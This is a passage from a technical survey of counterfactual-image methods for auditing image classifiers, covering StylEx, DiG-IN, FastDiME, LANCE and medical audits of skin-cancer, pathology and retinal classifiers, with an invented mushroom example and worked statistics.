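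Changing only one feature is an old experimental design. Shukla gives the example of a study in which faculty members judged applications for a laboratory manager job that were identical except for the applicant's name, and favoured John over Jennifer.

### An invented example with counts

The following example and all its numbers are invented. A classifier sorts photographs of mushrooms into "edible" and "poisonous". An auditor takes 200 photographs that it labels "edible" and searches for counterfactual examples with the target class "poisonous". The search succeeds for 160. The auditor sorts these by their most obvious change:

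- the cap changes colour or pattern in 70
- a wicker basket fades or disappears in 48
- the stem or gills change in 26
- nothing describable changes in 16

The basket is suspicious because people photograph edible mushrooms in baskets, but rarely poisonous ones. Only 60 of the 160 originals contained a basket, so it disappeared from 80 per cent of the pictures that had one. This doesn't mean that 80 per cent of these decisions depend on the basket, because the search made whatever changes were easiest and may also have altered the cap slightly in the same pictures.

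For the test, the auditor collects 200 new photographs of edible mushrooms with baskets, all labelled "edible", and replaces each basket with forest floor. As a control, the auditor uses the same editing tool to replace an equally large patch of moss in each photograph.

| | Basket replaced | Moss replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Label changes to "poisonous" | 46 of 200 | 8 of 200 |
| Average fall in the probability of "edible" | 0.23 | 0.03 |

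Six photographs change label under both edits, 40 only when the basket is removed, and 2 only when the moss is removed. If the two edits were equally disruptive, the 42 photographs that change under only one of them should split about evenly. A split of at least 40 to 2 in the basket's favour would then have a probability of about one in five billion.

The auditor also adds a basket to 150 photographs of poisonous mushrooms that the classifier labels correctly. The label changes to "edible" for 27 of them, compared with 3 when the auditor adds a tree stump of the same size. This result would worry a developer most, and none of the original counterfactual examples showed it, because they all started from edible mushrooms.

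The auditor can now report that the classifier treats a wicker basket as a sign of edibility, and that the basket decides the label in roughly a fifth of the pictures that contain one. The developer might then retrain the classifier on edited pictures, as *BiasEdit* (2026) does after a statistical search for biased attributes.

### Ranking a generator's controls

*Explaining in Style* introduces StylEx, a method that automates much of the search for candidate features. It uses a kind of GAN called StyleGAN2, in which a long list of numbers, called style coordinates, controls the picture. A single coordinate often controls a single visible property, such as the size of a cat's pupils.

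A generator trained without the classifier may never learn to draw the details that the classifier uses. StylEx therefore trains the two parts of its image model, an encoder and a generator, with the classifier in the loop. The encoder compresses a picture x into a code. The generator receives this code together with the classifier's output for x, and has to produce a copy x′. Besides the usual penalties for unrealistic pictures and poor copies, the training loss contains the term

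L_cls = D_KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)]

where C is the classifier's list of class probabilities and D_KL measures how far one such list departs from another. The generator thus pays for losing any detail that matters to the classifier, however small it looks.

One classifier checked photographs of the retina for a swelling caused by diabetes. When the generator was trained without this classifier, it drew only healthy retinas, and changing its ten most influential coordinates flipped none of the classifier's decisions. When the classifier was included in training, changing ten coordinates was enough to flip all of them.

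A procedure called AttFind then ranks the coordinates. For a target class y, it takes a set of images that the classifier puts in other classes, shifts every coordinate s up and down in every image, and averages the effect:

Δ(s, d) = average over x of [C_y(x with s shifted in direction d) − C_y(x)]

Here C_y is the classifier's score for class y before conversion to a probability. AttFind picks the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect. It then removes the images whose score this change raised by more than a threshold and repeats the ranking on the rest. A feature that matters in only a minority of images can therefore still rank first in a later round.

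For a classifier of perceived age, changing the top coordinate adds glasses to a face or removes them. When the researchers showed people animations of this coordinate and asked them to describe the change in one to four words, everyone used the word "glasses". For all but one of the coordinates in this test, the descriptions shared at least one word. Comparing descriptions is a useful check on the naming step, because a change that people describe in different ways is hard to test.

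The ranking describes averages over the whole dataset, and the attributes that mattered most for one particular face were not the ones at the top. Changing up to ten attributes flipped only 25 per cent of the decisions between cats and dogs, and flipping 94 per cent took 40. StylEx uses the same generator to find a feature and to measure its effect, so if the coordinate for glasses also deepened wrinkles slightly, both results would be wrong in the same way. An auditor should therefore repeat the test with real photographs or another editing tool.

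### Images on which two classifiers disagree

A search doesn't have to start from a photograph. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, look for pictures that one classifier confidently puts in a class and another does not. They use Stable Diffusion with a sampling procedure that adds no randomness, so the finished picture depends only on the starting noise and the text codes fed in at each step. DiG-IN leaves the generator's weights alone and adjusts these inputs to maximise

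p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

where x is the finished picture and p_f and p_g are the probabilities that the two classifiers assign to class y. The search starts from a picture for the prompt "a photograph of" followed by the class name.

One comparison was between ConvNeXt, a network trained on ImageNet, and a classifier based on CLIP, which compares a picture with the text of each class name and chooses the closest match. For the class "steel arch bridge", the search found stone bridges. CLIP still labelled them "steel arch bridge", although ImageNet has the class "viaduct" for such bridges. CLIP similarly labelled a waffle "waffle iron", and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". CLIP seems to have responded to parts of the class name.

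Augustin and colleagues then found real photographs that produced the same errors. CLIP labelled 14 per cent of the viaducts in ImageNet's validation images "steel arch bridge". They altered some of the mislabelled images until CLIP gave the right answer. The changes were mainly to the shape of the arch, so CLIP may have been telling the two classes apart by shape instead of material.

If both classifiers rely on the same shortcut, they agree, and the method can't detect it. A disagreement also doesn't show which classifier is at fault. For example, ConvNeXt labeled an empty wine glass "goblet" and a vision transformer labeled it "red wine", and both were wrong.

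To examine shortcuts, DiG-IN also searches for edits to a real photograph that raise or lower the activity of a single neuron in the classifier's last layer of features. It penalises changes to the animal, so mostly the background changes. Raising a neuron that earlier research had marked as spurious for the class "fiddler crab" added sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed dramatically, even though the crab itself barely changed. For "prairie chicken", the background feature was dry grass.

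A similar search changed the surface of the water in pictures of a fireboat and an alligator. The classifier then labelled both "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and neither picture showed any part of a shark. Everyday words can be too coarse to name such features. Augustin and colleagues found four neurons that each responded to a different kind of water.

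### Explaining a mistake with named concepts

In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) started with 170 named concepts, such as stripes, snow, beds and blurriness. They usually collected 100 images with each concept and 100 without it, and used these to compute a direction for the concept in the classifier's internal features. They kept the 168 directions that separated new images well enough.

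The method starts from an image that the classifier gets wrong, and asks which mixture of concepts would correct the answer. It alters the internal features and never draws a picture. Let b(x) be the features of the image, t the last part of the network, which turns features into class scores, and cᵢ the direction of concept i. The search looks for weights wᵢ that

minimise L(y, t(b(x) + Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ)) + α Σᵢ |wᵢ| + β ‖w‖

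where L is the error on the true class y. The other two terms keep the weights small and few. A positive weight means that adding the concept would help, and a negative one that removing it would. Limits on the weights stop the search from adding a concept that is already in the image, or more of it than any example contained. In one case, the classifier had labelled a zebra an African hunting dog, and the concept that would have corrected this was stripes.

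To see whether the method finds shortcuts, Abid and colleagues trained 20 classifiers to recognise five kinds of animal. In each training set, one animal always appeared with a particular feature, such as dogs in snow. They then collected mistakes on pictures without that feature. On average, the method ranked the feature among its top three concepts for 95 per cent of the mistakes. For a control classifier trained without this pattern, the figure was 4 per cent, so the results depended on the classifier and not just on the pictures.

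An explanation takes less than 0.3 seconds on an ordinary processor and doesn't rely on an image generator, which could distort it. But the method can only name concepts in its bank. When Abid and colleagues left the planted concept out of the bank, the method returned concepts that resembled it or often appeared with it. If the missing concept is snow, an auditor who sees "mountain" may not make the connection. The method also needs a mistake to explain, and a shortcut causes few mistakes on ordinary test images.

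Their test on chest X-rays is weaker evidence. A classifier trained only on frontal views made mistakes on 150 side views, and "lateral view" ranked as the most harmful concept every time. The researchers had added that concept to the bank and had chosen only side views, so the test confirmed a suspicion they already had.

### Starting from the classifier or from a suspicion

StylEx and DiG-IN use the classifier's scores to determine what to change, and the user identifies the feature by looking at the result. A stress test starts from the tester's hypothesis. The tester chooses a feature that shouldn't matter, changes it without changing the true class, and measures the classifier's response. The predicted label stays the same for many of the edited images, and only those whose prediction flips are counterfactual examples. The concept bank combines the two approaches, since a person wrote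 the list of concepts but the classifier determines their ranking.

Searches and stress tests can miss different things. A search can find something its user didn't expect, as it did with the stone bridges, but it tends to make whatever change most easily reaches the target class. If a classifier depends strongly on a mushroom's cap and weakly on the basket, the search may never change the basket. A search is also limited to what its generator can draw. A stress test can measure even a weak dependence on the basket, but only if somebody has thought to test baskets. Augustin and colleagues raise this objection to tests with fixed lists of prompts, which overlook any fault outside the list.

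### Adding and removing a pacemaker

In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues used FastDiME to build a test of whether medical image classifiers rely on shortcuts. Like the later MaskDiME, FastDiME speeds up DiME by estimating the denoised image in a single step, and it uses a mask to limit which parts of the image change. It altered 1,000 faces in 46 minutes, while DiME took more than 12 hours.

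Suppose we suspect that a classifier for enlarged hearts relies on pacemakers. To test this, FastDiME adds a pacemaker to an X-ray or removes one, guided by a separate classifier trained to recognise pacemakers. The heart classifier only scores the X-ray before and after. The edit doesn't use the heart classifier's gradient, so it is unlikely to contain noise tailored to that classifier.

The researchers checked the test on classifiers whose dependence on the shortcut they could control. They made three training sets for each task. In the most biased set, all the patients with enlarged hearts had pacemakers and none of the others did. In the next, 75 per cent of the patients with enlarged hearts had pacemakers, compared with 25 per cent of the others. In the balanced set, half of each group had them. The table shows how far the predicted probability moved on average, in either direction,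 when FastDiME flipped the suspected shortcut.

| Images | Task | Suspected shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert chest X-rays | enlarged heart | pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| NIH chest X-rays | collapsed lung | chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| ISIC skin photographs | malignant lesion | ruler markings | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| CelebA faces | age | smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

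The effect grew with the bias in all four tasks. But a control is necessary, as the last column shows: a heart classifier trained on balanced data, where pacemakers didn't help predict the label, still changed its predictions by 0.12. An auditor who tested only one classifier and got 0.15 couldn't tell whether it relied on a shortcut.

The direction of the changes helps distinguish a shortcut, which pushes the score consistently one way, from the side effects of editing, which can push it either way. When pacemakers were removed, the changes almost cancelled out for the balanced heart classifier, averaging 0.01. The predicted probability fell by an average of 0.14 for the 75 per cent classifier and 0.40 for the most biased one.

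Comparing accuracy on different groups of patients is simpler, and it also pointed to a problem. Given one patient with an enlarged heart and one without, the most biased classifier ranked them correctly 98 per cent of the time in test data with the same bias, but 58 per cent in balanced data. Weng and colleagues argue that such a gap doesn't identify the shortcut. If X-rays with pacemakers also tend to carry a text marker, the classifier may be using the marker rather than the pacemaker.

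Their own test relies on the edit changing only the intended feature. If the pacemaker classifier has learned that pacemakers go with large hearts, FastDiME may shrink the heart while removing the pacemaker, and a sound heart classifier would rightly respond to the smaller heart. To reduce this risk, they used only patients with the disease to train the classifiers that steer the medical edits. The mask also limits side effects, but like MaskDiME's, it rules out tests for a colour cast.

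### Tests written in words

FastDiME needs labelled examples of each suspected shortcut. Text-guided image editing lets a tester describe the change instead, and a language model can suggest what to try. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automates the whole sequence. One network writes a caption for a test image. A language model then changes one element of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium (for example, from a photograph to a painting). A filter discards edits that would change the true class. Stable Diffusion alters the image to match the new caption, changing as little else as it can, and the classifier labels the result.

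They tried this on 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers often rely on context. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18, fell from 79.9 to 74.0 per cent, and three other models lost between 4.2 and 8.0 points. When the editor reproduced the images with their captions unchanged, ResNet-50 still scored 79.9 per cent, so the redrawing alone didn't cause the loss.

In one example, ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies, but not when the huskies were changed to schnauzers. To find patterns of this kind, Prabhu and colleagues grouped similar word changes within each class, then looked at the groups that most changed the probability of the true class. For howler monkeys, for instance, the colour of the background mattered. Grouping and naming the changes is much easier here than with a search, because every edit starts out as words.

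An edit can change more of the image than its wording describes. Changing "woman" to "lifeguard" also made the person muscular and altered their apparent gender. Some edits removed the object to be recognised, such as one that turned a typewriter into a stapler when the class was "space bar". In a check of 50 edited images, people found the original label still plausible for 95 per cent. If the other 5 per cent no longer showed the right object, and ResNet-50 had recognised four-fifths of them before the edit, they would explain about 4 of the 5.8 points it lost. The sample is too small for a firm estimate, but the average drop is weaker evidence of a fault than a specific contrast that somebody has inspected.

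LANCE also can't test what captions leave out. A caption for a smiling face would probably not mention a half-transparent copyright tag in the corner, so the language model wouldn't suggest removing it. Prabhu and colleagues concede that some visual changes are hard to put into words.

### Plates in the grass

An image generated from a prompt can differ from the test data in ways the prompt didn't specify. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion for photographs of "a plate in the grass". An ImageNet classifier recognised only 2 per cent of the plates, which made grass look like a severe weakness of the classifier.

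But the plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, and Stable Diffusion had drawn almost only empty ones. To match the original data, Vendrow and colleagues used each ImageNet class's training images to teach Stable Diffusion a new word for that class, much as TIME learns its words. On images generated with the new word for "plate", the classifier's accuracy was 90 per cent without grass and 75 per cent with it. Accuracy fell to 6 per cent when they used the word to generate empty plates. Photographs of a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass, confirmed that the missing food was the main problem.

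The first test measured a real fault, but the name for that fault was wrong. A developer who trusted the name would have collected pictures of plates on lawns, and the classifier might have kept missing empty plates. The control that exposed the mistake was easy to run, since the plain prompt "a photo of a plate" already produced empty plates.

### Harder tests and automatic checks

More recent stress tests use a classifier to help choose the edits, which makes them partly searches. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) uses a language model to propose ten additions to a plain caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A filter removes implausible sentences, an image generator draws the rest from scratch, and an object detector checks that the dragonfly is there. The method keeps the addition whose picture is hardest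 for a fairly weak classifier, then looks for another, up to three times. One resulting picture shows a dragonfly on a porcelain teacup in front of a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny planets.

Four classifiers averaged 77.0 per cent accuracy after one addition, 49.5 after two and 24.0 after three. On generated pictures without additions, accuracy fell by no more than about one per cent, so synthetic images don't explain the loss. Missing objects may explain some of it. In a sample of 699 pictures, 79 passed the detector even though people couldn't see the object in them. Choosing the hardest picture makes this problem worse, because a classifier is bound to do badly on a picture labelled as a dragonfly if the dragonfly is missing.

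One result comes closer to a named fault. For 569 images, the version with a hot-air balloon was the hardest for all six classifiers used for selection. Three other models, not used for selection, scored 11.9 points lower on the balloon versions than on other versions of the same images, which serve as the control. However, "balloon" is an ImageNet class, so a model that gives this answer for a picture with a large balloon in it isn't plainly wrong.

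Checking edits by hand is slow, but *EditInspector* (2025) found that leading vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, were poor at judging whether a text-guided image edit had succeeded. A model trained for the task did better.

A vision-language model's explanation of its answer can also provide a hypothesis to test. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) ask a model a question about a picture and have it explain its answer. They then edit the evidence the explanation cites and ask again. One model identified a racket by its strings. After an edit replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

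An unchanged answer can be correct, since a car without headlights is still a car. The test therefore also requires that the new explanation not rely on anything the edit removed. On 300 questions, another language model judged that the six models responded consistently to between 44 and 60 per cent of the edits. Ding and colleagues treat a failure as evidence that the explanation doesn't match what the model responds to, and a pass only as a failure to find an inconsistency. They also require each edit to change more than 10 per cent of the pixels in the target region and fewer than 30 per cent of those outside it. These limits are loose, so an edit that meets them could still change the answer through something other than the feature under test.

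## What audits of medical image classifiers found

Unlike in tests with planted faults, auditors of a working medical classifier don't know in advance what is wrong with it, and they may need a specialist to identify what changed in an image. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore had dermatologists describe the changes made by image generators to audit five classifiers that look for melanoma, a deadly skin cancer.

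### Five classifiers and ten generators

Two of the five classifiers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), are phone apps for the general public. DeepDerm is a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, trained on the same data. ModelDerm 2018 is an academic classifier, and a later version was approved for use in Europe. SIIM-ISIC is a smaller version of the model that won a 2020 competition, with three networks instead of 90.

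The audit needed the classifiers' weights, because the generators learn from the classifiers' gradients. DeGrave and colleagues unpacked the two apps' Android installation files and rebuilt the networks from their contents. Some other developers declined to share their weights, so the audit leaves out several prominent classifiers.

The audit tested five classifiers on dermoscopic images, which are taken with a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and on clinical images, which are ordinary photographs. The dermoscopic collection, ISIC, supplied 20,260 images and the clinical one, Fitzpatrick17k, supplied 889. All of them showed either melanomas or harmless marks that resemble melanomas. None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on a third collection of 282 photographs, the only one certain not to overlap with any classifier's training data.

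DeGrave and colleagues used an improved version of Progressive Exaggeration, the GAN method that redraws an image to get a requested score. Each generator works with only one classifier, and they also trained separate generators for each image collection, so they needed ten. Training each one took between a week and a month on a consumer graphics card.

### Why the audit compared two altered images

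From each original, the generator made a "benign" version and a "malignant" version. The dermatologists compared these two with each other instead of comparing either with the original. A simplified calculation shows the advantage. Let g be whatever the generator does to every image, such as a slight blur, and let c be the change that moves the classifier's score:

benign version = original + g − c

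malignant version = original + g + c

The difference between the two versions is 2c, because both contain the blur, g, and it cancels out. Someone who compared the malignant version with the original would see g + c, and might conclude that the classifier treats blur as a sign of melanoma.

Pairing can't remove an artefact that appears in only one of the two versions. If most melanomas in the training images lie next to a ruler, the generator may add a ruler only to malignant versions, even if the classifier ignores rulers. The original form of Progressive Exaggeration encourages this because its discriminator compares a generated image with real images that have the requested score, so the generator does better by copying anything those images have in common. DeGrave and colleagues changed the discriminator to compare generated images with real images of any score.

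To test this change, they trained a classifier on images without dots, then put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image used to train the generator. The generator altered the dot when trained with the old discriminator, which would have misled an auditor, but left it alone when trained with the new one. This is good evidence that the change prevents one kind of false finding, although a small dot in a corner is easier to leave alone than a property such as skin colour, which is hard to separate from the rest of the image.

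### Screening and blinded annotation

DeGrave and colleagues included an original image in the audit only if the generators for all five classifiers had produced a usable pair from it. A pair was usable if its two versions fell on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold and both dermatologists accepted them as free of obvious artefacts. Of the clinical images, 92 passed, and the researchers included 100 dermoscopic images to get a similar number, which made 960 pairs across the five classifiers. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so each dermatologist needed roughly 24 hours for all of them.

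Using the same original images for every classifier makes the results comparable. It also favours images that are easy to alter, so the audit may have missed faults that affect only those that are hard to alter.

The software shuffled the pairs from the five classifiers and put the benign version on the left or right at random. For each pair, the dermatologists first chose the version that looked more like a melanoma, then recorded every difference they noticed. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, for example "skin lines more prominent". For the remaining pairs, DeGrave and colleagues kept the free-text field and added a menu based on these descriptions, so the menu was not limited to features that somebody had suspected in advance.

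Both dermatologists were co-authors of the study, so blinding was important. They could often have guessed which version of each image the classifier considered malignant, because that version tended to look more like a melanoma to them too. But they didn't know which classifier they were assessing, and the differences between classifiers are among the most useful results.

### What the skin-cancer classifiers responded to

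Darker pigmentation of the lesion, a legitimate sign of melanoma, was the most common difference for every classifier and both kinds of image. The dermatologists saw it in most pairs. Several other features were also legitimate signs, but many features in the surrounding skin were doubtful.

| Feature | Prediction it favoured | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | all five |
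| More colours in the lesion | usually melanoma | all five |
| Irregular pigment network in the lesion | melanoma | DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD |
| Darker surrounding skin (clinical images) | melanoma | all five, most often SIIM-ISIC |
| Pinker surrounding skin | depends on the classifier | most |
| Visible grooves in the surrounding skin | harmless | mainly Scanoma and ModelDerm |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | usually harmless in dermoscopic images, sometimes melanoma in clinical ones | several |

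Unlike the other classifiers, ModelDerm treated darker lesions as less dangerous in dermoscopic images, a type absent from its training data. The dermatologists disagreed with ModelDerm more often than expected by chance about which version of an image looked malignant. They agreed most with Scanoma, although other classifiers detected melanomas more accurately, so a classifier that agrees more with dermatologists on this judgment isn't necessarily better.

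Some errors should also worry a developer more than others. Scanoma raised a false alarm over a dark lesion with an irregular pigment network, but the dermatologists would have ordered a biopsy of it too. Another of Scanoma's false alarms was partly due to a lack of visible grooves in the surrounding skin. ModelDerm missed a melanoma but classified a counterfactual version as malignant when the lesion was lighter and the image had more redness and less hair.

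The darker surrounding skin raises a question of fairness, because earlier research had found that such classifiers perform worse on dark skin. A classifier that takes dark skin as a sign of melanoma would be more likely to give false alarms for people with dark skin. SIIM-ISIC, which had been trained only on light skin, showed this pattern most strongly. But the generators may have mixed up skin tone with lighting and camera settings, and DeGrave and colleagues concede that they can't tell from the images which explanation is right. They consider both explanations worrying, since many cameras reproduce light skin more faithfully than dark skin.

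New medical evidence can also change whether a feature counts as spurious. In the doctoral thesis *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, which includes a revised account of the audit, DeGrave (2024) cites evidence that sun damage appears more often around melanomas than around harmless moles. Brown spots on the surrounding skin may therefore be a valid clue, although no established diagnostic guideline includes them.

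Hair is harder to justify as a basis for diagnosis. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the two dermatologists, suggests that a classifier's training images may have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. This could explain why hair sometimes made a "melanoma" prediction more likely in clinical images, but not why it usually made a "harmless" prediction more likely in dermoscopic ones. Where the training data is public, counting the hairy images could test her suggestion.

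### Testing the pink tint

DeGrave and colleagues wanted to confirm the findings without the generators, but for most features they saw no reliable way to do it. Nobody could, for example, add an irregular pigment network to a photograph and be sure that nothing else had changed. Colour was the exception, because a formula can shift the colour of a whole image without changing its shapes.

They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and ran the five classifiers again. Pinker images made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant. The directions of the effects generally matched those from the annotated pairs. The largest average effect was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's predicted probability of malignancy. The match also supports interpreting "pinker skin" in the pairs as a change in lighting or colour balance, which a different camera could produce.

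Heatmaps would probably not have revealed this colour cast, or others. DeGrave and colleagues tried three heatmap methods on the same classifiers and learned little except that a classifier might be using the lesion.

The colour test also shows why it is a mistake to rank features by how often they appear in the pairs. The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42 per cent of its pairs. Yet DeepDerm, not SIIM-ISIC, reacted most strongly to the colour shifts. The frequency of a feature depends on at least four things:

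- how many of the originals it could apply to
- how readily the generator changes it
- how strongly the classifier responds to it
- how easily a dermatologist notices it

The last two can conflict, because if a classifier is very sensitive to a feature, the generator needs to change it only slightly, and the dermatologists may then overlook the change. A low count is therefore weak evidence that a classifier ignores a feature. The audit also covered only realistic images of the two kinds studied, so it reveals little about rare objects such as plasters, or about patterns that people have no words for.

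### What followed the 2023 audit

The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, appeared in December 2023. DeGrave's thesis words many findings more cautiously than the first version. Where the first version stated that classifiers "consider" a feature, the thesis often states only that the feature appeared in their counterfactual images. The thesis adds that differences between the two dermatologists seldom led to conflicting conclusions about a feature's effect.

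These findings cover software available by 2023, and the ModelDerm version was already five years old. Learning how the current apps behave would require repeating the audit. The main change in later medical studies has been to generate images with diffusion models instead of GANs.

### Tumour classifiers on tissue slides

Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, present MoPaDi, the tissue method mentioned earlier that searches over a diffusion autoencoder's code. They applied it to classifiers for bowel, liver, lung and breast cancer. The classifier they studied in most detail predicts whether a bowel tumour has high microsatellite instability, meaning many errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. The correct answer comes from genetic data, but the classifier receives only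 images of stained tissue.

A tissue slide is too large for an image network to process at once, so software cuts it into square tiles. The label applies to the patient, and nobody knows which tiles justify it. The classifier therefore combines the codes of all the patient's tiles into one prediction, weighting some more than others. MoPaDi selects the five tiles on each slide that contributed most to the prediction and edits each tile's code separately.

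At the step sizes used, the classifiers assigned 98.8 per cent of the altered lung images and about 97 per cent of the altered breast images to the target class. The liver classifier did so for all of its altered images at the largest step. These rates are high partly because Žigutytė and colleagues chose the range of step sizes by increasing them until most images changed class. The classifiers also take MoPaDi's own codes as input, so the search can change that input directly. MoPaDi may not work as well on a classifier that uses a different image network.

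Three pathologists then reviewed sequences of four or five images that led from an original to its counterfactual example, and marked on a checklist which features they saw in the first and last images. They reviewed 52 sequences for the bowel classifier. When the target class was high instability, glands disappeared, the tumour grew in solid sheets and mucus increased. When the target was the opposite class, orderly glands returned. These changes fit what pathologists already know about such tumours.

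The lung images revealed more about the classifier. Some tiles that it now labeled adenocarcinoma, a cancer that forms glands, still had features of squamous cell carcinoma, which doesn't. The label changed even though those features remained, so the classifier may rely more on other features.

This survey was less open than the dermatologists' annotation because its checklist of expected tissue features gave pathologists nowhere to report an unexpected one, such as a tint. Žigutytė and colleagues also counted a feature as present even if only one of the three pathologists had marked it. For breast cancer, two reviewers described the changes freely, but they saw tiles from only eight patients in each direction, so a reported 87.5 per cent means seven of the eight patients.

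### Realistic images and agreeing classifiers

To test realism, the three pathologists and a trainee each looked at 300 tiles, half real and half synthetic, without being told which were which. They mistook 41.7 per cent of the synthetic tiles for real ones. Each did better on the real tiles, so their overall accuracy was above 58.3 per cent, somewhat better than guessing. The result makes it less likely that crude artefacts misled them in the survey, but it is not evidence that the visible changes caused the flips.

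Žigutytė and colleagues trained three more classifiers for microsatellite instability, each on features from a different large pathology network. As MoPaDi altered a tile further, all three classifiers' predictions moved in the intended direction. Like the earlier test with a distilled copy, this result makes it unlikely that the predictions moved because of noise tailored to one network. But all three classifiers were trained on the same patients as the original. If slides with high instability in that collection tended to come from particular hospitals, all four classifiers could have learned the same shortcut.

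### Splitting a score change into staining and structure

That possibility was a real concern because many of the altered tiles had visibly changed colour, which Žigutytė and colleagues attribute to differences between the centres that supplied the slides. They therefore measured how much of each score change came from the stain and how much from tissue structure.

For every original and its counterfactual example, they made two hybrids. One has the original's structure with the counterfactual's stain, and the other has the counterfactual's structure with the original's stain. Write f₀ for the original's score, f₁ for the counterfactual's, f_stain for the score when only the stain has changed and f_structure for the score when only the structure has changed. The two contributions are then

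stain = ½ [(f_stain − f₀) + (f₁ − f_structure)]

structure = ½ [(f_structure − f₀) + (f₁ − f_stain)]

Each formula averages the effect of making one change first and the effect of making it second. The two contributions always add up to the full change, f₁ − f₀. These contributions are the two-contributor case of Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint result among contributors.

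Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original image scores −4 and the counterfactual scores 5. Changing only the stain raises the score to −3, and changing only the structure raises it to 3. The stain then contributes ½ (1 + 2) = 1.5 and the structure ½ (7 + 8) = 7.5, which add up to the full change of 9.

Across 108 test patients, edits towards high instability raised the score by a median of 8.9, with median contributions of 7.4 from structure and 1.1 from stain. Edits away from high instability lowered the score by 7.6, with 6.6 from structure and 0.7 from stain. Structure contributed more than stain in every patient. In about a fifth of the patients, structure and stain changed the score in opposite directions when the edit moved away from high instability.

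This is reassuring about the stain, but the classifier could still be using shortcuts. Žigutytė and colleagues acknowledge that the program that swaps the stains can't separate colour from structure perfectly. If hospitals also cut or preserved tissue differently, the program would probably treat those differences as structure. A median of 1.1 is small next to 8.9, but an effect of that size could still change the result in a borderline case.

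### An explanation of the classifier, not of the disease

Žigutytė and colleagues treat the altered tiles as explanations of the classifier, not as pictures of what genetic instability does to a tumour, and any biological idea drawn from the images needs separate evidence.

Given one tumour with high instability and one without, the bowel classifier ranked them correctly only about 73 per cent of the time, and 67 per cent of the time on frozen tissue from another collection. Its counterfactual examples gained immune cells when the target class was high instability. This matches established biology, which suggests that the classifier has learned something real. If the images had shown a pattern unknown to medicine, the classifier's low accuracy would have left little reason to believe in it. Žigutytė and colleagues expect images from weak classifiers to be more useful for exposing shortcuts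 and half-learned features.

### Eyeliner and dark X-rays

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023; journal version 2024), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues looked mainly for new biology but also found several likely shortcuts. They applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks on photographs of the eye, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists then discussed what each of the most influential attributes showed and why it might help the classifier.

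Some tasks served as positive controls because doctors already know which visible signs indicate the condition. For cataracts, StylEx found the spoke-shaped clouding that eye doctors look for. For abnormal chest X-rays, it found an enlarged heart.

Another classifier predicted low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of the eye. Thicker and denser eyeliner made this prediction more likely, and also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. Anaemia is common among women of reproductive age, so the panel concluded that the classifier had probably learned to use make-up as a sign of sex. For chest X-rays, darkening the image made a classifier more likely to predict "abnormal". Staff often X-ray the sickest patients at the bedside with portable machines, which give more variable exposures, so the panel suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise images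 from these machines.

These explanations are plausible, but the panel knew what each classifier predicted, and experts can find a plausible reason for almost any pattern. For example, one attribute StylEx found in the classifier that predicted patients' race was the height of the collarbones in the X-ray. The panel considered two explanations, bedside X-rays and curvature of the spine, but both would have produced the opposite of what StylEx found. It then suggested that the cause might be an unusual mix of patients in the training data, which may be right but needs testing.

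The experts also saw some attributes change that they couldn't explain or even describe clearly. Lang and colleagues present all their interpretations as hypotheses and make no causal claims. Ilana Traynis, who worked on this study, later wrote *Explaining counterfactual images* (2023), a commentary on the skin-cancer audit. She writes that physicians' ability to name medically meaningful features makes such audits easier.

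### Retinas that doctors took for real

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, tested how realistic and meaningful altered retinal images look to specialists. They added or removed signs of diabetic eye disease using DVCE, the diffusion method guided partly by a robust classifier. Ten ophthalmologists and AI researchers saw three images at a time and tried to pick out the generated one. They were right 36.3 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. Images from an older method without a diffusion model were easy to spot.

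In a second test, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 generated images for disease, and got 81 per cent of the real ones and 78 per cent of the generated ones right. If the edits had been medically meaningless, they should have scored much lower on the generated images. However, most participants in the first test had taken these generated images for real, so the result reflects the method at its best. The selection also left out images that had failed to change the classifier's answer, which, with the settings used, happened in 14 per cent of the attempts to turn a diseased retina into a healthy one.

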